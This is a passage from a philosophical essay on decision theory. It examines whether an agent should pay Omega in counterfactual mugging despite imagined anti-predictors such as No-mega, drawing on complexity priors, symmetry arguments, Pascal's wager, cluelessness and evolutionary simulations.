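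*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents who choose policies and value what they perceive. The proof constructs a series of environments whose payoffs exceed any computable function infinitely often. Infinitely many terms in the sum for expected utility are then at least 1, so the sum does not converge. No policy is then better than another, whether the agent is deciding to pay Omega or making any other choice, so she needs a remedy even if she doesn't expect to meet a predictor.

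### Remedies and what they do for Omega

De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. If no outcome is worth more than B dollars to the agent, No-mega can cost her at most B, and paying is the better policy when B is below 4,950 × 2^d. With d = 100 extra bits, B can be as high as 6 × 10^33. With two extra bits, B would have to be below $19,800, which is a strangely low limit on how much someone can value an outcome. So bounding utility makes the sums converge, but the argument about Omega then works only if No-mega is a good deal more complex.

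*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that bounds are hard to set. Suppose an immortal agent can enjoy 20 billion units of pleasure and places no value on any more. After perhaps a million years it would reach the limit and starve, because nothing it did would matter to it. If the limit is too high, a mugger can still exploit the agent. The starvation problem doesn't arise if each further unit adds a little less than the one before and the total approaches the limit without reaching it, though such an agent would eventually care very little about anything more.

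The other main remedy is to reduce a being's weight in proportion to the stakes. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this, arguing that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of X people, so a person chosen at random has a chance of at most about 1/X, up to a constant factor, of being one of them. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It was meant for cases that involve many people, but it extends fairly naturally to a single long life, in which very few moments can decide what happens in the rest of it.

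The leverage penalty helps Omega more than a bound does. If both beings' weights shrink in proportion to their prizes, N cancels out of the comparison. Paying is then the better policy when 4,950/10,000 > 2^(−d), so two extra bits of complexity are enough, however much No-mega offers.

*Pascal's Muggle* describes the drawbacks of this remedy. A mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and his listener still has to disbelieve that he can save a googolplex lives, because no human could take in the googol or so bits of evidence required. Later a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy, and her colleague rejects them because they would let our descendants create a googolplex people. Claims about large but less extreme stakes are easier to accept. If the universe could hold 10^80 centuries of life and its fate depends on the hundred billion people who have ever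 lived on Earth, the penalty is around 10^(−68). About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that, and our eyes take in far more every second. Yudkowsky found the resulting state of mind unsatisfactory but saw no better candidate than combining a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* adds that, under this rule, our prior probability that people alive today can do anything about global warming should be less than one in a billion, since warming will affect so many later generations. It still argues for a penalty exactly proportional to the stakes, because the mugger can always overcome a smaller penalty by raising his offer, while a larger one might lead an agent to refuse to pay $20 for a large prize but agree to pay a penny 2,000 times for prizes that add up to the same amount.

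A cruder remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines a man who ignores any chance of one in twenty or less, and so agrees to play a game in which he wins a penny on nineteen faces of a die and loses everything he owns on the twentieth. If Omega has a weight of 2^(−1000), any threshold that excludes No-mega for being improbable in itself will almost certainly exclude Omega too, leaving the agent no reason to pay. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, offers a subtler rule, under which agents who are already uncertain about the value of their options need not pursue extreme payoffs of sufficiently low probability.

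### The length of a being and the length of its world

So far the comparison has been between descriptions of two beings, but a simplicity prior over environments gives weight to programs that generate everything an agent observes, so each program has to produce a whole world. A world can be much simpler than the things in it. A program that states a few physical laws and a starting point might be short, but if it runs long enough, it might produce minds whose direct descriptions would be enormous.

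The figure of 1,000 bits for Omega makes sense only if Omega arises from simple laws. *Pascal's Muggle* points out that Thor sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, but a program that simulated Thor's whole mind would be longer than one that simulated the equations. Writing out Omega's mind directly would likewise take far more than 1,000 bits.

But the same laws could also give rise to No-mega. The program wouldn't have to specify No-mega separately, so its rule would take no extra bits. How likely we are to meet each being would then depend on how often it appears in worlds with simple laws, not on how long its description is.

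Complexity can still matter because a program that generates an agent's observations must also specify where in the world she is. Suppose that a world contains a thousand Omegas for every No-mega and that all positions take equally long to specify. The positions in front of an Omega then have a thousand times as much combined weight, which is equivalent to a difference of about ten bits. This difference depends on how common the beings are, so we can't determine it from the wording of their rules.

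The best reply is that simple things are often more common. It takes fewer coincidences to produce a being with a simple motive, and a being who cares about how people would treat some other being seems to need an unusual history. This is plausible, so the complexity of No-mega's rule is some evidence that such beings are less common than predictors. But the reply depends on how minds come to have their motives, and one strong pressure toward motives like No-mega's could easily outweigh it.

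### With and without an agreed machine

Suppose that everyone agrees on a reference machine, and that a bound on utility or a leverage penalty limits the prizes. If the description of No-mega's world is at least two bits longer than that of Omega's, p is at most one fifth, well below the threshold of 0.331, and the agent should pay at Nesov's stakes. This would answer the claim that nothing fixes the weights closely enough, at least for these two beings. It would not cover the Miser or the liar, whose descriptions would have to be compared separately.

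Without an agreed machine, the conclusion depends on how large the difference in complexity is. If translating between two machines takes *a* bits in one direction and *b* bits in the other, a difference of *d* bits on the first machine is at least *d* − *a* − *b* bits on the second. A 100-bit difference therefore still supports paying if the two translations take no more than 98 bits in total. Translating between ordinary programming languages usually takes thousands of bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a difference of that size. The difference would probably change much less than the theorem allows, because the descriptions of Omega and No-mega share most of their parts and a new language would lengthen or shorten both together. A 100-bit difference might therefore survive, though a 2-bit difference might not.

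## The argument that opposite anti-predictors cancel out

The complexity argument compares No-mega with Omega, while another argument compares No-mega with its opposite. For every being that punishes a disposition, one can imagine another that rewards the same disposition equally. If an agent has no reason to expect one more than the other, she can ignore both, because her expected loss from the first equals her expected gain from the second. She can then decide what to do by considering only the problem as originally stated.

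### Metanomega and Yes-mega

This argument is nearly as old as No-mega. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader defined Metanomega as No-mega reversed, a being that pays anyone it predicts would pay Omega. The reader thought the two beings were about equally likely to be watching, so the agent's decision should depend mostly on Omega. If both offer $10,000 and have equal weight, payers and refusers each collect from one of them, and payers come out ahead by the $4,950 they expect from Omega's game.

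In a 2010 LessWrong thread, a participant called the same being Yes-mega. The original poster replied that No-mega was only one of countless mind readers who might reward or punish people for what they would do in imaginary situations, and asked how anyone could be sure that all of them together favoured Omega.

The reply was that any being that does X if it predicts that the agent would pay Omega, and Y otherwise, has a "dual" that does Y if it predicts payment and X otherwise. Every being is the dual of its own dual, so the whole class divides into pairs. If the two members of each pair are equally likely, the class adds equally to the expected values of paying and refusing.

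This recipe also gives Omega a dual, which makes Omega's speech and then pays people who would have refused. The defender answered that this dual is a liar and has far less weight than Omega, because the story stipulates that Omega is honest. The objector saw that this answer undermines the rest of the argument, because if honesty affects the weights, some liars will have honest duals, and those pairs will no longer balance.

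The defender then changed the definition so that a dual reverses both its behaviour and its description of that behaviour. Under this definition, Omega's dual is honest, and an agent can refuse it and still pay Omega. But the dual no longer responds to how people would treat Omega, which was the reason for introducing duals. The two never agreed on a definition. The argument needs a rule for pairing beings that applies to all of them and still leaves Omega without an effective partner. The defender also admitted being somewhat uneasy about cases where the symmetry is slightly broken and the stakes are high.

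Nesov used the argument in 2020, in reply to the post that gave Omega and No-mega equal weight. He wrote that the incentives of unspecified No-megas are "all over the place", so they almost certainly cancel out when an agent compares precommitments.

### The scores in the 2026 post

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives a numerical version of the argument. It pairs Newcomb's Revenge with Newcomb's Apology, where the opaque box holds the million if the agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem. It also pairs a being who gives a million to anyone who uses CDT with one who does the same for FDT. All four cases break the post's conditions for a fair problem, either through deception or by rewarding a theory directly. The symmetry argument is meant to show that including them makes no difference.

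| Problem | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A million for using CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A million for using FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The payoffs in Revenge and Apology add up to $1,002,000 for each theory, and those in the last two cases add up to $1,000,000 for each. If the members of each pair have equal weight, the theories' totals differ only because of Newcomb's problem, where FDT gets $999,000 more.

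The weights needn't be exactly equal. Let *n*, *r* and *a* be the weights of Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology, and suppose that the last two cases still balance. FDT's lead is then

999,000*n* + 1,000,000(*a* − *r*)

which is positive as long as *r* − *a* is less than 0.999*n*. Revenge may therefore outweigh Apology by almost the entire weight of Newcomb's problem before CDT moves ahead. How generous this is depends on how much of the total weight belongs to Newcomb's problem.

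| Joint weight of Revenge and Apology, as a multiple of Newcomb's problem | Revenge's share of the pair above which CDT is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% |
| 2 (all three equal) | 74.98% |
| 10 | About 55% |
| 100 | 50.50% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% |

If the three problems are equally likely to begin with, Revenge has to become about three times as likely as Apology to reverse the result. If the mirror cases together are a thousand times as likely as Newcomb's problem, Revenge needs to be only about 0.2% more likely than Apology. If the prize in Revenge and Apology were a billion dollars, FDT could tolerate only a thousandth as large a difference between their probabilities.

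The post applies the same reasoning to its example of daemons who secretly enjoy being tortured. Daemons who hate it are equally easy to imagine, and the post treats the two possibilities as cancelling. Nobody has to check that they cancel exactly, because the ordinary evidence that torture hurts has nearly all the weight. That puts the torture case at the top of the table, or above it. Newcomb's problem belongs there only if it is much more likely than its strange relatives. The post anticipates that some readers will put Newcomb's problem in the same unrealistic category as Revenge and Apology, and turns to more everyday cases.

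### A mirror for Newcomb's problem

If every case has a mirror image, it seems Newcomb's problem should have one too. Reversing its rule gives a predictor who rewards two-boxing in the problem at hand, so followers of both FDT and CDT two-box and get $1,001,000. Across Newcomb's problem, this mirror image, Revenge and Apology, followers of FDT get a total of $3,003,000 and followers of CDT get $2,004,000, which is still a difference of $999,000 in FDT's favor.

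This is a good reason to treat Newcomb's problem differently from Revenge. If a predictor announces its rule and applies it to the choice an agent is making now, she can adapt when the rule is reversed, so the reversed case doesn't cancel her gain in the original. She can't adapt if the predictor instead responds to what she would choose elsewhere, where she doesn't know the rule.

This reason disappears if the opposite predictor lies, stating Newcomb's rule but filling the box for two-boxers. An agent can't distinguish it from the honest predictor, so she must choose the same way in front of both. If they are equally likely, taking one box is worth $500,000 on average and taking both is worth $501,000. Taking one box is therefore better only if honest predictors are at least slightly more common than lying ones. The 2010 defender relied on that stipulation for Omega.

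The symmetry argument is weaker in counterfactual mugging, because No-mega could be the mirror image of either Metanomega or Omega. If Omega, No-mega and Metanomega have equal weight, paying is better by $4,950 per unit of Omega's weight. If the list contains only Omega and No-mega, again with equal weight, refusing is better by $5,050 per unit. The symmetry argument doesn't determine which list is right, since each being on either list is as easy to imagine as the others.

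Nesov saw this difficulty and wrote that the "real problem" is how to include Omega in the calculation instead of discarding it as one more No-mega. Before the agent has heard of the thought experiment, Omega is only one of many possible beings. If she assumes that the effects of all these beings cancel out, Omega's effect is cancelled too, and neither policy is better than the other.

In the 2010 thread, Nesov had explained that to prevent this, Omega would have to convince the agent that No-mega had negligible weight in all the possible worlds she cares about, not just prove that No-mega is absent from the world they are in. Another participant called this a very tall order. By 2020 Nesov's solution was to reason from a state of knowledge that includes the thought experiment but not the result of the toss. Cancellation lets an agent who already has that state of knowledge ignore beings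 nobody has mentioned, but it doesn't give her a reason to adopt that state in the first place.

### Many gods

Critics of Pascal's wager have used mirror beings for much longer. Pascal's argument, in its usual form, multiplies the probability that God exists by an infinite reward for believers, so any probability above zero gives belief infinite expected utility, while unbelief has only finite expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains, the many-gods objection is that "God does not exist" lumps together many possibilities, including other gods with other demands. Diderot remarked that an imam could use Pascal's reasoning just as well.

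An imam's god still rewards some kind of belief. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, by the philosopher Craig Duncan, describes a closer match for No-mega, a "skeptic-favoring god" who saves people without religious beliefs and annihilates the rest. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* describes a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. If any such god has a positive probability, unbelief has infinite expected utility too.

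Critics who reject Pascal's wager by symmetry cancel Pascal's God against a mirror god who favours skeptics, whereas defenders of FDT cancel the mirror beings against one another and keep the stated predictor, Omega. A defender of Pascal could do the same by cancelling the mirror god against another, unspecified god who rewards belief, and keeping Pascal's. So anyone who uses symmetry both to keep Omega and to reject Pascal's wager needs to explain why God should be included in the cancellation and Omega shouldn't.

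A similar difficulty arises with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises Pascal a vast reward in return for his wallet. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply. Pascal may discount the tiny chance that the mugger will pay if he might receive many symmetric rewards, which nobody has mentioned to him, for refusing. Once those possibilities cancel, only the wallet is left to consider, so he should keep it. Omega also asks for money and speaks of a large reward. If an agent treats that reward as Hiller and Hasan treat the mugger's, only her $100 is left to consider, so she should refuse to pay.

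Pascal's defenders have mostly answered by denying that the gods are equally probable. This helps only if probabilities still matter when every option has infinite expected utility. Duncan shows that they should, with two lotteries that draw one marble from a million. One pays if the marble is among the 999,999 black ones, the other if it is the single white one. The first ticket is obviously better, and it would be absurd to say that the difference vanishes when the prize becomes infinite. He therefore replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number H. If p_c is the probability of a god who favours Christians and p_s that of one who favours skeptics, Christian belief is better than unbelief when

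p_c − p_s > f/H

where f is a finite number that depends on what is at stake in this life. As H grows, the right-hand side approaches zero, so the slightest difference in probability decides. With finite stakes in Newcomb's problem, the inequality between mirror cases had to reach a certain size. Here almost any inequality is enough, which justifies the unease of the 2010 defender.

The proposed reasons for favouring Pascal's God resemble those for favouring Omega. The philosophers William Lycan and George Schlesinger appeal to simplicity, arguing that "absolutely perfect" is a simpler description than those of rival gods, which leave many questions open. *Betting on God* (1999) argues that their strategy fails. Jeff Jordan appeals to tradition, and would ignore gods whom no living religion has ever worshipped. Another paper called *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack,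 2012) answers that nonbelievers have no reason to give tradition such weight, since the belief that demons spread disease was also traditional for centuries. Even someone who accepts Jordan's rule has several traditional religions to choose from.

Pasternack prefers tests that come from the form of the wager, much as defenders of FDT prefer tests of fairness. A trickster god who rewards people on a whim fails because nobody can calculate the expected utility of worshipping him. A deceiver who corrupts people's reasoning fails because anyone who accepted his existence could no longer trust the calculation that led them to accept it. No-mega passes both tests because it applies a fixed rule and doesn't interfere with the agent's reasoning.

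Paul Bartha offers a more unusual reply, in which a person repeatedly adjusts her credences in proportion to how well it pays to bet on each god. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* works through an example with a jealous god, who rewards only his own followers, and a very nice god, who rewards everyone. If p is the credence in the jealous god, one round of adjustment changes it to

p/(1 − p + p²)

The credence in the jealous god rises from 0.5 to 0.67, then 0.86, then 0.98, and approaches 1, because a bet on that god wins whichever of the two exists. Bartha accepts only credences that stay stable under this process, and he argues that this requirement favours jealous gods. It excludes gods such as the "perverse master" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, who punishes people for betting on him. Bartha's method breaks the symmetry by letting payoffs determine beliefs,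 but *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* doubts that utilities alone can ever be a good reason to revise a credence. An agent who applied the method to predictors would come to expect the ones worth preparing for, whether or not they were common.

### Equal ignorance and equal weights

The remaining argument for equal weights is that we know of no reason to favour either mirror being. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines this kind of reasoning about the remote effects of our acts. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Over the centuries, these effects will almost certainly matter more than the help itself. A natural reply is that the good and bad effects cancel out.

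Greaves distinguishes two versions of this reply. One version, that the effects will actually cancel out, is false. If each of many independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. For 10,000 effects, it is about 80 units.

The same criticism applies to Nesov's remark about incentives being all over the place. Suppose a prior contains Omega and 10,000 other beings of similar weight and generosity, each as likely to favour payers as refusers. The others' incentives will mostly cancel, but the remainder will typically be about 80 times as large as Omega's. An agent whose prior assigns definite weights to all of them can't assume that the remainder is zero.

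Greaves defends the other version, which is about expectations. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If we give each story and its counterpart the same credence, the unforeseeable effects contribute exactly zero to the difference in expected value. For predictors, this version requires an agent to give each being the same weight as its mirror image, however numerous and varied the beings are.

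This argument depends on some form of the principle of indifference, which requires equal credences in possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The standard objection is that the principle contradicts itself when we divide up the possibilities differently. Greaves's example is a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. We know only that its cover has a single colour. Our credence that it is red should be one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/*n* if they are *n* different colours. Many philosophers have concluded that the principle is false. Greaves thinks that this goes too far. If someone is about to toss a coin we know nothing about, any credence in heads other than one half seems arbitrary, and the statistics of medical trials often start from similar assumptions. So some restricted version of the principle must be right, although nobody knows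 how to state it.

Dividing the cases more finely causes less trouble for mirror beings than for the coloured book. Every version of Revenge has a counterpart in Apology, so a consistent division splits both and keeps their weights equal, whereas splitting Revenge alone would raise its weight. The division does lower the weight of Newcomb's problem. If Revenge and Apology each split into ten versions and all 21 cases have equal weight, FDT is still ahead, but it falls behind once Revenge has more than about 52.5% of the pair's combined weight.

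The division is less obvious when we classify beings by their motives instead of their rules. A being that despises gullibility, admires thrift, or dislikes Omega might reward people who would refuse Omega. A being that admires generosity might reward people who would pay. If we weight these four motives equally, beings that reward refusal get three quarters of the weight. We could add more reasons for rewarding payment, but these motives are not exact opposites, and the principle of indifference doesn't determine when the list is complete.

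### When reasons point both ways

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cases, we have some reasons to think one act will have better remote effects and other reasons to think the alternative will, and it is unclear how to weigh them. One example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Because these arguments are not symmetric, a person who finds both inconclusive need not give each side a credence of one half.

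Duncan's objection to Pascal reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks scripture is very weak evidence in favour of the god who rewards Christians. But he also argues that a god who left people without sufficient evidence and then rewarded them for respecting that lack would be less unjust than one who rewarded them for ignoring it. Both gods are extremely improbable, and he doubts that anyone can tell which is more probable by a margin of, for example, 0.001%. He concludes that the wager is indeterminate, not that the two gods cancel out. The ordinary advantages and disadvantages of religion would settle the choice if the gods cancelled out exactly, but they can't settle it when the difference is unknown and the stakes are enormous.

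The same distinction applies to anti-predictors. If we know only that No-mega and Metanomega have opposite rules, they are as symmetrical as the stories about the old lady. Once we have views about how minds acquire their motives, or what sort of being would bother to test people, we have reasons of different kinds on both sides, and equal weights are no longer the natural starting point.

Greaves considers representing this state of mind by a set of credences instead of a single one. Let *e* be the amount by which No-mega's weight exceeds Metanomega's, as a multiple of Omega's weight. With prizes of $10,000, paying is better than refusing by

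4,950 − 10,000*e*

for each unit of Omega's weight. If *e* may lie anywhere from −1 to 1, this ranges from $14,950 to −$5,050. Under a liberal rule that Greaves describes, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every credence in the set, so the agent may either pay or refuse. Under a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any of them, so she may do neither. Greaves also takes seriously the sceptical view that she should simply settle on one credence and act on it.

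*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. If so, we might not be able to assume that beings cancel out even when they differ only in having opposite rules.

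## The argument that rewards for trustworthiness are more common than rewards for its opposite

Giving predictors and anti-predictors equal weight makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about how common each is. People know a good deal from ordinary life about how others respond to character. They hire, lend to and confide in others according to how much they trust them, and almost nobody pays people for being likely to break their word. This experience may therefore justify giving more weight to ordinary predictors.

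In April 2023, a commenter on Schwarz's post about Newcomb's Revenge cited Nate Soares for the claim that problems like Newcomb's are everywhere, and added that we "run into revenge-style games much less often". Someone who gives you power over them because they judge you trustworthy is doing roughly what Newcomb's predictor does.

A job interview can have the same structure. Suppose a candidate who looks confident gets a job worth $100,000 however he behaves afterwards. One who looks shy gets nothing if he then acts timidly, and suffers $10 worth of embarrassment if he acts boldly. After the first impression, acting timidly is never worse for him than acting boldly. But people who are going to act timidly tend to look shy, so candidates who choose timidity for this reason tend to miss out on the $100,000 job to avoid $10 worth of embarrassment.

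### A ride out of the desert

The usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert with no money. A driver offers to take her to town for $1,000, payable on arrival, but he takes only people he thinks will pay. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so followers of CDT refuse. Followers of EDT also refuse, because they already know he has rescued them, but followers of FDT pay.

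*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) counts being left in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000 and assumes that the driver judges people correctly 70% of the time. To make this a question about frequency, we can add a reverse driver, who makes the same offer and judges equally well but takes only people he thinks will *not* pay. The agent can't tell the two drivers apart.

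| Disposition | Ordinary driver | Reverse driver |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay in town | −$300,700 | −$700,300 |
| Would refuse in town | −$700,000 | −$300,000 |

Being someone who pays is better unless reverse drivers make up more than about 49.9% of all drivers. She only needs to know that ordinary drivers outnumber reverse ones, which is hard to doubt. How often people get lost in deserts doesn't affect the decision.

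### What the driver gains

One reason rewards for trustworthiness would be more common is that those who reward the opposite tend to lose money. Suppose the detour costs a driver $400 and half of all hitchhikers would pay him $1,000. Of the passengers an ordinary driver takes, 70% pay, so he makes an average of $300 a trip. Only 30% of the reverse driver's passengers pay, so he loses an average of $100 a trip and eventually has to stop or change his rule. Employers and lenders who preferred unreliable people would go out of business for the same reason, and No-mega gets nothing in return for its $10,000.

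Omega and Newcomb's predictor don't profit either, so selection against beings who lose money by following their rule would remove them along with No-mega. The explanation works for the driver, who does profit, but it works for Omega only if Omega stands for someone who also profits.

Such a person could be one of two farmers who know that lightning will ruin one of their barns, with each barn equally likely to be hit. The farmer who is spared can spend $100 to save the other's $10,000 harvest, and each will help only if he thinks the other would have helped him. A farmer who would help gains $4,950 on average, as in counterfactual mugging, but here the neighbour who rewards him gains the same amount. A farmer who instead helped only people who would have let his harvest rot would lose $50 on average. So mutual aid gives some support to paying Omega, though the farmers, unlike Nesov's agent,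 usually know about the arrangement before the storm.

### Simulations of readable dispositions

Topper tested FDT in a simulated population whose members play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Some players follow CDT and always defect, some always cooperate, and the rest follow FDT and decide after seeing a signal that identifies their opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. A follower of FDT assumes that others of her type who see the same signal will act as she does. With these payoffs, she cooperates only when the signal indicates that her opponent also follows FDT.

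The table gives each type's average payoff in the first generation, when all three are equally common.

| Player | Against CDT | Against unconditional cooperators | Against FDT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| CDT | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In each generation, Topper paired 10,000 players at random 100 times, then replaced 1% of them in a way that favoured types with high payoffs. Another 0.1% changed type at random. Followers of FDT came to dominate. They also did well in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs, and when the signal was right only about 65% of the time. When it was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and did no better than followers of CDT. When followers of CDT started as the large majority, followers of FDT still took over within 1,500 generations, but only because random changes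 kept adding to their numbers. Without those changes, followers of CDT continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

Topper also ran Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which has the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time, FDT took over within 100 generations. With random prizes and accuracies, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs.

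These results are weaker evidence about how common such rewards are than they may seem. In the prisoner's dilemma, followers of FDT do slightly worse than followers of CDT against both of the other types, and they lead overall only because of their games against one another. They cooperate with players whom the signal identifies as followers of FDT, so they reward a decision procedure, which the conditions in *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* forbid predictors to do. In the game with boxes, every predictor rewards one-boxing. Topper assumes an environment without anti-predictors and finds that FDT does well in it.

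Suppose the simulation also included a being who sees the same signal, pays 10 to anyone it identifies as a follower of CDT, and pays 1 to everyone else. Followers of CDT would average 9.1 from this being, and followers of FDT would average 1.45. In the first generation, FDT would stay ahead only if encounters with this being made up less than about 8% of the total. Once nearly everyone followed FDT, the limit would be about 24%. The incentive explanation gives a reason to expect few such encounters, since the being pays out and receives nothing, but the simulation doesn't.

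In a smaller experiment, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) put eight language models in a simulated world where they hunted for food, two for each of four moral types: universal cooperators, reciprocators, players loyal only to kin, and selfish players. In one setting where players could see each other's types, kin-loyal players survived in none of four runs and selfish players in one. When food was scarce, kin-loyal players attacked selfish ones pre-emptively, so selfish players were punished for being visibly selfish. But visibility didn't always help universal cooperators, who survived in two of four runs under scarcity and in all four when the experimenters hid everyone's type. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

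### Values other than money

Schwarz replied to the 2023 commenter that real people care about the other person, their own integrity and reputation, and punishing unfair offers, as well as things like money, pleasure or years in prison. He agreed that problems like Newcomb's might be common if people cared only about the latter. But a hitchhiker who values keeping her word at more than $1,000 pays the driver even if she follows CDT, so the driver rewards her honesty regardless of her decision theory.

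*Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* similarly argues that decision rules rarely disagree, and that when they do, one can often deal with the case by changing some other part of the description. Counting integrity among the hitchhiker's payoffs would be one such change.

Schwarz's point is a good answer to the claim that everyday life constantly rewards FDT over CDT, but it gives less support to the argument from anti-predictors. A being who punishes people for paying drivers would punish an honest follower of CDT as severely as a follower of FDT, so the point removes cases from both sides of the comparison. If Schwarz is right, the choice between the theories matters less than FDT's supporters think, but rewards for trustworthiness can still outnumber rewards for its opposite in the remaining cases.

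A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* had a different doubt about the hitchhiker. A driver who reads faces isn't running the hitchhiker's decision algorithm, so FDT, strictly applied, may not tell her to pay him. Someone replied that a human driver is probably a fairly good predictor of a human who applies FDT as well as humans can. If the first commenter is right, experience with drivers is evidence in favor of being trustworthy, but FDT's supporters would still have to show that their theory makes people trustworthy.

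### Extortionists and other natural anti-predictors

Some real people punish a cooperative disposition. An extortionist looks for victims who will give in and leaves alone those he expects to refuse. He is an anti-predictor for the hitchhiker's problem if he targets people because they hand over money when asked. Unlike No-mega, he profits from his rule, so the incentive explanation implies that people like him will exist.

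Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes a similar point against David Gauthier. Gauthier had argued that people exclude the untrustworthy from mutually beneficial agreements, and that most of us are too easy to read to fake trustworthiness. Parfit replies that, if so, people can also benefit from being disposed to ignore threats and to carry out their own. In one of his cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats no longer work and that he has nothing to gain by staying. In effect, the robber rewards madness for entirely selfish reasons.

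Incentives therefore don't always favour dispositions we admire. Bribery resembles No-mega even more closely, since a briber pays an official for being willing to betray someone else. But the briber needs an official whom an employer already trusts, and he needs that official to keep their agreement. This is a reason to expect rewards for betrayal to remain less common than rewards for reliability, though we can't calculate the ratio from it.

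The table compares three dispositions, assuming everyone reads them correctly. The extortionist approaches only people he expects to give in and takes $5,000 from each.

| Disposition | Driver in the desert | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps promises and gives in to threats | −$1,000 | −$5,000 |
| Keeps promises and ignores threats | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Breaks promises and ignores threats | −$1,000,000 | $0 |

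Keeping promises while ignoring threats does at least as well as either alternative with both people, so we can prefer it without deciding how much weight to give each person. FDT recommends this combination, and Topper's simulation also favours cooperating selectively, since unconditional cooperators did worst. Extortion is therefore evidence against paying everyone who asks, but not against paying the driver.

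It is less clear whether this is evidence against paying Omega. Someone who hands $100 to a stranger and gets nothing in return may look to an extortionist like an easy victim. If he can't distinguish her from people who give in to threats, he will threaten her too, and she will either have to pay or suffer whatever he does when she refuses. A policy of paying Omega but refusing extortionists avoids this harm only where others can see that she treats the two differently.

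### Frequency and stakes

In the LessWrong thread *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a reader recalled that they first saw Newcomb's problem as a contrived trick to punish CDT, and assumed that any other theory would run into some strange scenario of its own. The reader changed their mind after thinking about AIs that could simulate people accurately, and came to judge theories by "winning in as many realistic scenarios as possible".

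But counting scenarios ignores how much is at stake in each. In the table above, a rescue is worth far more than $5,000. If someone could only give in to everyone or to no one, she should therefore give in to everyone unless extortionists were about 200 times as common as drivers in the desert. High stakes can also work in an anti-predictor's favour. If trustworthiness earns someone $100 on each of 10,000 occasions, it is worth $1 million over her life. A one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a being who pays $1 billion to the untrustworthy would cancel that gain.

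Experience can put some limit on such chances. If each person had more than 3 chances in 100,000 of meeting this being, the probability that none of 100,000 people would have met it would be below 5%. So a record of 100,000 lives without such a meeting is fairly strong evidence that the chance is no higher than that. At 3 in 100,000, the prize would have to exceed about $33 billion to outweigh the $1 million. A longer record would raise that figure, but no finite record can rule out every larger prize. The record is also less informative about beings who punish people by withholding something, because someone who misses No-mega's $10,000, unlike someone the bank turns down, may never learn that there was anything to miss.

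Generalizing from people to more exotic predictors is even harder. Drivers, employers and farmers reward reliability because they need things from others and can't simply take them. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* notes that FDT's inventors had in mind AIs able to inspect one another's source code. If such systems depended on trade with one another, they would have reason to favour partners who keep agreements, as drivers do, but also to look for partners who give in, as extortionists do. Omega, as Nesov describes it, needs nothing from the agent and will never meet her again, so neither reason applies.
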